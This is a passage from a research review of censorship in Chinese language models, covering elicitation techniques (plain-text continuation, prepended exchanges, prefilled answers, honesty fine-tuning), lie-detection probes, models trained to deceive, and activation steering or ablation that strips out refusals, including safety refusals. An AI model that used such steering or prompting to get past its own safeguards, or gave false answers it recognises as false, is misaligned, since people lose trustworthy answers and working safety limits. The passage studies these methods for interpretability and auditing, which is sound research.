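| Technique | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instructing the model to be honest | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
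| Having it continue plain text, without the chat template | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Putting other exchanges before the question | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Training it on unrelated honesty data | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Having it write the user's turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The largest change came from training the smaller model on honesty data. In each example, an assistant gives an answer, which may be misleading, and then has to say whether it was honest. The examples cover subjects such as preparing for a language exam, and none concerns censored topics. After this training, the share of facts the model stated rose from 26.5% to 73.2%. The share it contradicted and the share it never mentioned each fell by about half that increase.

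The training may have worked for some reason other than its focus on honesty. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by a Western model, also made the Qwen models more truthful. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers to the same instructions, training on those lowered the honesty scores, though elsewhere they describe the result as similar to no training. Either way, further training alone doesn't loosen the censorship, so something about the answers matters. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values". But Western text can't be the whole explanation, because honesty data written by Qwen models generally worked better than honesty data written by Anthropic's Claude.

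Putting other exchanges before the question also had an indirect effect. The researchers used general-knowledge questions with truthful answers, but random chat also helped noticeably. They suspect models may lose their censorship training in conversations with many turns. This fits masking well if most political training examples are single questions with single answers.

Telling the smaller model to be honest mostly replaced false answers with refusals, which rose from 18% to 35%. Supplying the first words of an answer helped both models modestly. Qi and colleagues had found that refusals in Llama-2 depended largely on the first few tokens, so if official framing were equally shallow, a neutral opening should have removed most of it. But when given the start of an answer about how Liu Xiaobo's relatives fared after his Nobel Prize, Qwen3-32B continued that they were treated "in accordance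 with relevant laws".

Having the models write the user's turn failed to draw out the suppressed facts. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. Qwen3-32B went on to answer its own question, but the answer was almost always still censored. So the official line doesn't depend only on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Leaving out the chat template altogether worked much better.

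The researchers also tried changing the models' activations during answering, either to suppress refusals or to push the model towards truthful statements. With either method, Qwen3-32B gave about 85% of the facts, but the smaller model gave only about 40%. Suppressing refusals nearly eliminated them in the smaller model, but the share of its answers containing falsehoods rose from 45% to 58%. A model that can no longer refuse may instead give the official account more often.

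### Results on larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tested three much larger models, using only the two best techniques that don't require access to the weights. The figures are again the share of facts stated over ten answers.

| Model | No technique | Plain text | Other exchanges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
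| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

These gains are larger than those the same techniques produced in the Qwen3 models. Plain text also reduced the share of facts that R1 contradicted from 25% to 2%. When asked in the ordinary way about restrictions on Islamic practice in Xinjiang, R1 replied that citizens there enjoy freedom of belief. When unrelated exchanges came before the question, it described demolished mosques, banned religious schools and state-appointed imams.

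R1's reasoning often referred to those earlier exchanges before turning to how to answer the user. One trace, about the 2018 removal of presidential term limits, described the user as having asked about many subjects and shown no strong ideological bias. The exchanges may therefore have worked partly by changing what R1 inferred about the user, which Ozerov also suspected in his audit.

No technique removed all the falsehoods. With the most effective one, 17% of the larger Qwen3 model's individual answers still contained a falsehood, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini. For the smaller model, the figure was 37% after the honesty training that recovered many facts.

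Three Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo and Moonshot's Kimi, had high honesty scores even without techniques for drawing out suppressed facts. But Kimi's denials of the Zhuhai attack show that a good score on these 12 subjects doesn't rule out censorship of others.

### Whether the facts were already in the models

The honesty data, the random chat and the general-knowledge questions contained none of the facts about Falun Gong or Xinjiang, so a model that states them afterwards must have learned them earlier, and post-training must have left them in place. This is very strong evidence for specific details, such as Li Hongzhi leaving China in 1996, which a model is unlikely to guess.

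Other facts are easier to guess. Anyone who knows that Liu Xiaobo was a jailed dissident could suppose that the police watched his family. The transcripts suggest that some recovered answers are guesses like this. After various techniques, Qwen3-32B described the house arrest and harassment of Liu's wife but called her Liu Naiyu in one answer, Zhang Lili in another and Wang Jie in a third. Her name is Liu Xia, which some other answers got right. These mistakes look like poor memory rather than censorship, since the official line gives no reason to invent a name for her. Some of the falsehoods that survived every technique are probably memory errors too, so the remaining error rate doesn't measure remaining censorship.

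Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 26.5% to 73.2%, but it could explain part of it. Researchers could measure how much by giving the same honesty training to a model that had never read about these subjects.

The choice of questions also limits the result. The researchers looked for questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered falsely and sometimes correctly, because a correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge. This is sensible for testing truthfulness techniques, but less neutral for measuring how much knowledge survives post-training, because it favours subjects on which some knowledge is known to survive. The questions also concern the best-known aspects of each subject. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a model knows of a minor local protest, or about questions that it always refuses.

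The researchers chose the questions based on Qwen3-32B's answers, so this selection can't explain why R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 did badly on them without help and very well with it.

The reference facts also come from American models. One wrote the reference answers, another extracted the claims, and a third checked them and graded the Chinese models. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 98% is partly automatic, since the test measures agreement with claims taken from its own answers. The source hardly matters for dates, arrests and the existence of Charter 08, the manifesto that Liu Xiaobo helped to write, because independent records confirm them. But one reference fact is the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police action in a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". That is a reasonable interpretation, but a model could know everything that happened in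 the station without agreeing with it.

Measuring the probability a model assigns to fixed statements avoids some of these problems, because the model does not have to answer a question. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) does this for 31 facts on eight sensitive subjects, comparing one true statement with up to three false ones for each fact. A model with 8 billion parameters strongly favoured the true statement that the Chinese government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989. When the true statement was more provocative, saying that China censors discussion of the massacre, the model favoured a false alternative just as strongly.

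This suggests that suppression can vary a lot within a single subject, but the two items differ in both content and tone, so either could explain the difference. A low probability also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because training a model not to write a sentence lowers that sentence's probability.

### Whether the models can recognise their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could tell their true answers from their false ones. They showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They scored the model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers it flagged and the share of true answers it accepted, so random guessing would score about 50%.

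| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answers | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges them as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its own last answer was accurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe reads the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The smaller model caught 96% of its false answers but also rejected 29% of its true ones. The 29% figure is uncertain because the reported percentages suggest it gave only about 30 clearly true answers.

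Asking the models to admit to false answers worked less well. The smaller model admitted to problems in 21% of its false answers and 52% of its true ones, which is worse than guessing. But it had some success judging another model's answers, so it can tell true from false to some extent. Its post-training therefore seems to affect what it will say about its own answers separately from what it can recognise.

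These results are consistent with a model that has learned that the official account is false, but a model could also do well on this test by recognising the style of official answers. The question covered bias and evasion as well as accuracy, and official answers often use distinctive phrases about what the Chinese government "has always" respected and protected. A model could learn from foreign reporting that such language is propaganda and flag it without checking the claims. Researchers could test this by rewriting true statements in official language and false ones in the style of a news agency.

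The probe looks like better evidence, because the researchers trained it on pairs that contained the same statement and differed only in the instruction, which was either to be truthful or to be false. The researchers take its success on political answers as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But on a standard test of true and false statements about everyday subjects, the probes did little better than chance. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random false statement above a random true one, was 0.61 for Qwen3-32B and 0.53 for the smaller model, where 0.5 is chance. They did better at recognising deceptive role-play, with an AUC of about 0.8, so they may be detecting something closer to role-play than to stating a falsehood.

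Larger training sets seem to help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reused the 90 questions on six models and reported AUCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model, though only on answers that a judge had rated clearly true or clearly false.

### Natural and artificial liars

When researchers train a model to hide something, such as the user's sex, they know exactly what they put in. But Casademunt and colleagues say such a secret may be narrow, easy to detect for incidental reasons, or unlike the dishonesty that arises in ordinary development.

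In their own results, having a model write the user's turn had worked well on several artificial models with secrets, but it made the Qwen models state fewer facts. Someone who had tested techniques only on artificial models would have chosen a poor one for the Qwen models.

A more basic problem is that a model trained to deceive may not be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence without representing it as false. The paper surveys seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and finds limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. If a lie detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad or the model may not be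 lying.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose visible reasoning stated a belief that their answers denied. When prompts told the original models to lie, detectors that read activations or output probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in balanced accuracy. On the 13 trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

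Chinese models avoid part of this problem. When one gives a correct and detailed account of a censored event, researchers don't have to worry that they planted the information themselves.

But outsiders don't know what the company's training examples contained. And if a model absorbed the official account from state media in pretraining, a false answer could accurately reflect one of two contradictory accounts it learned. Cooney and colleagues' doubts about belief apply here too, though the doubts about knowledge largely do not.

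### Knowing an account without believing it

In the plain-text technique, the researchers gave each of the three large models a passage that presented a censored Chinese assistant's reply and then introduced an unbiased assistant's reply, which the model had to write. A model needs the facts to write that reply, but it doesn't need to believe them.

R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often continued past the requested answer and invented further examples. R1 wrote an official reply and a frank one on Taiwan, Hong Kong, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and the origins of Covid. In one continuation it added wealth inequality. The official reply praised China's success in reducing poverty, and the frank one gave figures for the gap between rich and poor. These continuations are good evidence that R1 has learned which subjects Chinese assistants avoid and what critics say about those subjects. They give no reason to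 think that R1 holds the critics' view, since it wrote both replies with equal ease.

It isn't obvious what it would mean for a model like R1 to believe something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes a practical definition, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If we assume that R1 believes the official account of Xinjiang, we predict its ordinary chat answers well and its plain-text answers badly. The reverse is true if we assume that it believes the critical account. We predict best by assuming that R1 has learned both accounts and which settings go with each. By this definition, R1 may have no single belief about religious freedom in Xinjiang.

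The other techniques are less open to this objection because they don't ask the model to play a character. After the honesty training, the smaller Qwen3 model gave frank answers to ordinary questions inside the chat template. Yet training can also change which character a model plays by default. The contrast between the two versions of Alpaca suggests this, since they had the same questions and differed only in the source of the answers. Training on a Western model's answers may have made Qwen3 behave more like a Western assistant, which includes speaking freely about Tiananmen.

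None of this affects the evidence that facts survive, because a character can't state a date that the model never learned. But it makes these experiments nearly uninformative about whether an earlier leaning survives, since almost all the questions are about what happened or what others have said about it. Even R1's frank answer on term limits gave the arguments of supporters and critics without favoring either side.

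### Why the censorship gives way so easily

Casademunt and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why such simple techniques worked. The censorship training in these models may be relatively weak, or the techniques may work on even the most capable current models. In the second case, auditors could also use them to look for unwanted behaviour in future models.

Chinese regulation gives some support to the first reading. A company whose model passes the national standard's tests has little commercial reason to train it to keep to the official line when someone leaves out the chat template or fills the conversation with trivia. The official line may be shallow because companies didn't try to train it more deeply.

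The second reading is supported by the fact that these techniques exploit general features of post-training, not anything specific to politics. Qi and colleagues found that safety training in American models was also easy to disrupt, even though developers had strong reasons to make it robust.

Researchers could help decide between the readings by applying the same techniques to the same Chinese models' refusals to help with weapons or fraud. If the models still refused those requests but revealed the suppressed political facts, the censorship training would be the weak part. If the techniques worked equally well on both, the results would be stronger evidence about post-training in general than about how hard these companies tried to suppress the facts.

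## Finding and removing the censorship signal inside models

Prompting can show that a model still has a suppressed fact, but it reveals little about why the fact is missing from the model's ordinary answers. Researchers who have the weights can look for the cause directly by reading the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and changing some of them while it runs. If removing one small component made a model describe the events of 1989 accurately, that would be good evidence of masking, because the removal adds no facts.

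### Probes, directions and ablation

A language model passes text through a few dozen layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B each list has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually read the list for the last token of the prompt, at which point the model has processed the whole question but hasn't started to answer.

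A probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "sensitive" if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as questions about Tibet and questions about Western Sahara. Training the probe does not change the model.

To find a direction, researchers average the activations for each kind of question and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0.5) for neutral questions and (4, 4.5) for sensitive ones. Subtracting the neutral average from the sensitive one gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

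Ablation takes this direction out of the activations. Frank uses the formula

h' = h − α(h·v)v

where h is the list of activations for a question, h' is the changed list and α is the strength. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. For a question with h = (5, 5), it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. At strength 1, the formula subtracts 7v, or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't extend along v at all.

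| Strength α | Changed activations h' | Extent along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | (5, 5) | 7 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−3.4, −6.2) | −7 |
| 8 | (−28.6, −39.8) | −49 |

A strength above 1 therefore removes the direction and pushes the activations the opposite way. At strength 8, they extend seven times as far in the opposite direction as they originally did. Frank's main tests on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20.

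Even strength 1 can go too far, because the average neutral question in this example has a component of 1 along v, not 0. *Steering the CensorShip* avoids this by measuring from the average of prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers.

### Why a perfect probe score can mean nothing

Frank trained probes on 48 questions, half about six subjects that are sensitive in China and half about comparable subjects unrelated to the Communist Party. The probes labelled every question correctly at every layer tested in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, probes that separated questions about food from those about technology also scored 100%. Probes trained on the original 48 questions with randomly shuffled labels did the same from the third layer on.

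The probe's score on the 48 questions it learned from is no evidence about the model, because the probe could fit any labels. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always do the same for 48 points.

Frank's better test trains the probe on five subjects and tests it on the sixth. The best probes for eight models scored between 94% and 100% on average. With shuffled labels, probes scored about 50% in a similar test on questions left out of training, so the models represent something that the sensitive subjects have in common.

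The scores are somewhat inflated, because Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results. When averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, the scores were 79% for GLM-4-9B and 83% for Phi-4-mini, and changed little for the other models. Some tests are also tiny, with only one sensitive question and one control each for Hong Kong and Covid.

It is less clear what the probes detect. The control questions aren't about China, so a probe might do well just by detecting that a question is. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would be better controls.

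The probe tests whether a model recognises a kind of question, not whether it has stored the answer. A model that had lost every fact about the 1989 killings could still recognise the word "Tiananmen" and associate it with other sensitive subjects. The scores therefore give no evidence about whether the facts survive or which way the model leaned earlier.

### Yi and the difference between recognition and policy

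Frank uses "routing" to mean the learned step between recognising a subject and choosing how to answer it. The main example of recognition without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Frank reports that probes separate sensitive from neutral questions well in this model, but that the model refused no political questions in English and only about 6% in Chinese. Frank thinks Yi's post-training never connected the recognition to refusal.

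Yi is a weaker example than it looks. Frank left it out of the main results because of data quality problems, and doesn't report its score on held-out subjects or how closely its answers follow the official line. Its low refusal rate alone can't show that it has no political policy, since the Qwen3.5 models also avoid refusing but give the official line.

GLM-4-9B is better evidence for the same point. Its probe scored 95% on held-out subjects, although its Chinese answers were mostly accurate and free of propaganda. The probe for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%. A model can evidently learn to recognise these subjects without learning to censor them. It most likely learns this in pretraining, where articles about Tiananmen and Tibet share many words and themes.

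Masking requires this separation, since post-training could attach a new response to a subject that the model already recognises. But the separation is also compatible with overriding, because a developer could attach a refusal to the subject and also damage the model's knowledge of it. To tell masking from overriding, researchers have to change the activations and read the model's answers.

### Removing the political direction from three models

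Frank ablated the political direction in GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, then had people classify the answers. Frank also ablated a safety direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, for comparison. The results below are counts out of 32 answers per condition, converted from percentages.

| Type of answer | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
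|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Politically evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The results are too weak to support Frank's conclusion that the ablation removes the censorship and that these models then simply answer the question. Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers, which could easily be chance. Four of the six evasive answers remained. Ablating the political direction produced 24 answers that were accurate or partly factual, and ablating the safety direction produced 25, so the small improvement may not depend on the political direction.

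The chosen models had little room to improve. Phi-4-mini was a Western control, and GLM-4-9B was already mostly accurate. Only the DeepSeek model had given a lot of propaganda in Frank's tests, and that was in Chinese, whereas these questions were in English. Frank also pools the results for the three models, so the table doesn't show whether the DeepSeek model improved.

The figures for refusals have a similar problem. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model, while ablating unrelated directions (sentiment, formality and random ones) had only small effects. But the DeepSeek model had refused only two of 48 questions (4.2%) before ablation. Eliminating its refusals was therefore a change of 4.2 percentage points, the same size as the largest change from ablating an unrelated direction.

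The contrast is much better for Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6% of 72 questions. No unrelated direction changed that rate by more than 2.8 points. However, a political direction computed from all eight subjects in Frank's broader set of questions lowered the rate only to about 18.4%. The drop from nearly 100% refusal to none came from a direction both computed from and tested on Tiananmen questions.

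*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political questions, and 8 of the 9 were about Tiananmen. A direction that suppresses these refusals could be specific to that subject rather than control censorship in general, so the result may reflect Qwen3-8B's refusals as much as the method.

Frank had also used half of the Tiananmen questions in the original test to choose the ablation strength. Frank repeated the test with new questions and found almost no refusals after ablation. But Qwen3-8B had answered all ten new questions without ablation, so the repeat can't show that ablation works.

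### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B stopped refusing after the political ablation, but only one of 96 answers was accurate. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism in the 1950s and then punished the critics.

Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained wrong events or wrong dates. The paper's table gives 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, a total of 59%. Another 14% were generic filler that lost the subject. Adding these gives 73%, or 72% using unrounded figures, so Frank's 72% probably includes filler, which is a failure but not a false historical claim. A further 19% of the answers were incoherent.

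Frank's explanation is that facts and policy are entangled in Qwen3-8B. The direction that marks a question as sensitive would also carry the information that the event took place in China in 1989, so removing one would remove the other. The main evidence is that ablating the safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events, which suggests that ablation alone doesn't cause such errors.

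But the comparison may not be fair. The formula moves the activations by α(h·v), where h·v is how far the question already extends along the direction. Frank computed the political direction from political questions, so they probably extend much further along it than along the safety direction, which is nearly perpendicular to it in this model. In the two-number example, ablating v at strength 8 moves the activations by 56. If the same question extended only 0.5 along another direction, the same strength would move them by 4.

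The same objection applies to the sentiment, formality and random directions. A better control would push the activations equally far in an unrelated direction. Still, the safety ablation did make 15% of answers incoherent, so the difference in distance may not explain everything.

The specific mistakes suggest another explanation. The political direction points from the control questions towards the sensitive ones, so strengths above 1 push the activations back towards the controls and possibly past them. The controls cover subjects unrelated to the Communist Party, and Pearl Harbor and Waterloo would fit well among them. The intervention may have made the model answer a question about a different event, while leaving its knowledge of 1989 intact in the weights.

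Frank could test these explanations by adding strength 1 and reporting the answers separately for each strength. The published table combines the strengths, although Frank notes that answers become less coherent at strength 20. If the wrong events appeared even at strength 1, the direction would probably carry information about the subject itself, but if they appeared only at higher strengths, damage from the intervention would be the more likely cause.

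Whichever explanation is right, these errors are poor evidence that post-training overrode the facts. Casademunt and colleagues recovered most of their reference facts from the larger Qwen3-32B by changing its activations in other ways, so Frank's ablation may have been a bad one.

### Steering refusals and skipped reasoning

Steering is a closely related technique in which researchers add a chosen amount of a direction to the activations or subtract it. *Steering the CensorShip* computed a direction from harmful requests that models refused and harmless ones they answered. Subtracting it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing harmful requests on one benchmark from 0.91 to 0.06. Adding it raised the probability of refusing harmless requests from 0.01 to 1.00. A single direction can therefore be used to reduce or increase refusal, though these requests weren't about Chinese politics.

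The researchers studied political censorship in three Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's outputs. They counted how often the models refused and how often they skipped their reasoning.

| Model size | Sensitive prompts: refused | Sensitive prompts: reasoning skipped | Harmful prompts: reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 60% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 5% |
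| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 3% |

The models refused sensitive prompts almost always without reasoning first. In at least another third of the sensitive prompts, they skipped the reasoning but answered without a refusal phrase, often repeating the official line, so skipping is not just a side effect of refusing. The models rarely skip reasoning for harmful requests, so they appear to treat political subjects differently from dangerous ones.

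The researchers call this skipping of reasoning "thought suppression" and found a separate direction for it. They could measure the suppression very precisely because the first token after the opening reasoning marker shows whether the model will reason or stop at once. Subtracting the direction made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to reason. In one example, it then listed reasons why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject, including government censorship.

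This is evidence that the model had the information, but the study gives selected examples and doesn't count how many facts came back.

An example about Taiwan is more relevant to disposition. Without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and supported the official position that there is one China. When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of the direction, it reasoned and described the issue as complex. When they subtracted three times as much, it called Taiwan an independent nation.

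The last answer is not necessarily the model's original, uncensored opinion. The answer changed with the amount of steering, and there is no evidence that any particular amount restores the model's earlier leaning. Steering far enough along a direction may produce a position that the model would never have favoured at any stage of training.

### Political refusals in a larger model

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) achieved the best results on removing political refusals. They steered the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B and tested it on 340 prompts about Chinese politics. An AI judge counted official framing, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, along with stock apologies.

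| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Safety refusals before | Safety refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, without reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues regard 24% as complete removal, because some of the prompts could reasonably count as incitement. The steering lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's score on engineering questions from 77% to 68%, although its scores in most other subjects changed little.

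The researchers tried eight combinations of method and training data on the large model. Only one kept safety refusals at 99%, and the other seven left them between 81% and 92%. This shows that someone can remove most political refusals from this model without removing the safety refusals, but not that the two are easy to separate.

The researchers also didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate. They infer that the steered model kept substantial knowledge of the subjects because it often described several viewpoints. Frank's experience with Qwen3-8B is a good reason to check accuracy. A judge that checks only for refusals and official framing could count a confident answer about the wrong event as a success.

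They also take the steering direction's ten largest components making up only 1.9% of its total magnitude as evidence that refusal is spread over many dimensions and isn't a single direction. This doesn't follow, because a single direction can be spread over many dimensions, just as (0.6, 0.8) is one direction spread over two. Better evidence against a single refusal direction would be that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

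### Do political and safety refusals share a direction?

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Frank used it to compare the political direction with a safety direction based on 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In the Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi models, the cosine was close to zero at most layers, but in GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 in the early layers.

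Such estimates depend heavily on the prompts. GLM's estimate fell from 0.93 to 0.16 with a broader set of political questions, and Yi's cosine fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when Frank used 120 safety pairs instead of eight. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions also usually have a cosine near zero, so a badly measured direction can look separate from everything else.

Adding the direction for one kind of refusal can also increase other kinds, even when their directions differ. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hateful requests, impossible ones and questions too incomplete to answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction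 mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests tested. This suggests that different kinds of refusal share some mechanisms but not all. None of the 11 kinds of refusal studied was state censorship, so the study makes a similar arrangement in Chinese models plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

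Frank's results for Qwen3-8B may be consistent with this. Frank writes that ablating the safety direction removes the model's political censorship, even though that direction is perpendicular to the political censorship direction. But in the paper's table, 35% of the answers after this ablation were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate. The safety direction may affect political refusals in this model, but removing it doesn't end the censorship.

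Politics and refusal are also linked in models that aren't state-aligned. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) erased the concept of politics from the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Its refusal rate on politically sensitive prompts from several countries fell from 63% to 15%. Part of the drop could come from damage to the model, because they leave nonsensical answers out of the refusal rate, and the same erasure made a related safety model stop working entirely.

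These findings limit what we can learn about safety training from political censorship. If political and safety refusals depend on different directions, a developer may have trained one thoroughly and the other lightly, so we could infer little about safety refusals from how easily political ones are removed. The two seem to depend on different directions in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 4-billion-parameter models, removing political refusals also removed many safety refusals, so results about one are a better guide to the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, but they tested only one large model, and it also differed from the small ones in design.

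The comparison also covers only refusals. A model with ordinary safety training usually declines to explain how to make a weapon, but it doesn't deny that such weapons exist. Experiments on safety refusals are therefore a poor guide to how deeply post-training embeds official framing in a model.

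## How one model's base and chat versions differ inside

Post-training may have created the direction that controls refusals in a chat model, or the direction may have existed already. Researchers have to look inside both the base and chat models to find out which.

A self-published study from May 2026 compares the base and chat versions of Qwen3.5-9B, whose base version describes sensitive events accurately in plain text. The study uses 200 prompts in four classes and derives three directions from the activations, one for whether the topic is sensitive, one for refusal and one for the style of the answer. In the chat version, the middle layers compute how to respond and several later layers carry the result redundantly, so disabling a single late layer should change little.

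### Old recognition, new responses

Both versions of Qwen3.5-9B separate the four classes of prompt with about 95% accuracy or better, but the cosine similarity between their matching directions falls from about 0.93 at the start of the network to about 0.5 in the middle layers. Unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0, so the matching directions are still related in the middle layers.

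The results suggest that the chat version recognises a question about Tibet much as the base version does, and that post-training changed how the middle layers determine the response, which is consistent with masking. If post-training had taught the model to recognise sensitive subjects, the base version should have been worse at separating the prompts. If it had only attached a refusal at the end, the directions should have matched through almost all the layers.

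Other explanations are possible. Probes easily separate classes of prompts that differ in vocabulary, as Frank's did for food and technology. Training a base model to be any kind of assistant also changes its middle layers. A fairer test would check whether the political directions moved further than a neutral one, such as sport versus music. Because the base model already leans towards the official line inside the chat template, some of the links between sensitive subjects and official answers may predate post-training.

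The study's interventions are better evidence that the facts survive. Moderate changes to the activations restored factual answers, but excessive changes made the model give another falsehood it had learned in training. A researcher who tried only one strength could therefore conclude that the facts were intact or that they were gone, depending on which they chose. An excessive change may also explain the wrong events in Frank's ablation of Qwen3-8B.

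The study covers one small model and relies on an AI judge. The topics of Kosovo and Catalonia also wrongly trigger the trained response, so the direction for sensitive topics may partly represent separatism in general.

### What post-training changes in other models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes similar comparisons in Western models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The results show which internal changes to expect from post-training that doesn't teach a government's positions.

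To find where a model stores a fact, researchers used pairs of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false sentence but replaced the activations for one word at one layer with those from the true sentence, then measured how far the model's output moved from "false" to "true". They repeated this for every word and layer to map how much each affected the output. The maps for Llama's base and chat versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The correlations miss some small differences because the researchers set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero.

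When researchers copied activations between the two versions, those from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but those from the chat model often failed in the base model. Post-training had evidently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

The direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed either. Across six datasets, a probe trained on the base model and one trained on the chat model differed by less than four percentage points in how accurately they classified the chat model's activations.

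For refusal, by contrast, the fully trained chat model used a different representation from the base model's. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. But adding the base model's direction to a version of Llama trained only on example answers made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the base model did have some usable representation of refusal.

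A drop in similarity for refusal directions is therefore normal and doesn't need a political explanation. A drop for the sensitive-topic direction would be more informative about Qwen3.5-9B, provided similarity for neutral topics didn't also drop.

Du and colleagues studied facts that nobody had trained the models to deny, such as which country a city is in, so their results don't show that post-training preserves suppressed facts equally well. To test this with their copying method, researchers could insert the base Qwen model's activations for a question about 1989 into the chat version. An accurate answer would suggest that the chat version can still use the base model's representation of the event, especially if activations from a different question didn't have the same effect.

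### Subtracting ordinary assistant training

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to separate unusual effects of post-training from ordinary ones. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the chat version's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. This should teach the base model most of what changes when a model becomes an assistant. If the newly trained model and the chat version still differ on some other kind of prompt, post-training probably changed how the chat version processes those prompts in a way that everyday prompts don't reveal.

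For each new prompt x, they measured the remaining difference by

s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_chat(x)‖

where h_ref and h_chat are the activations of the retrained base model and the chat model at the end of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. They also used a version based on the angle between the activations. They then expressed each group's average as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

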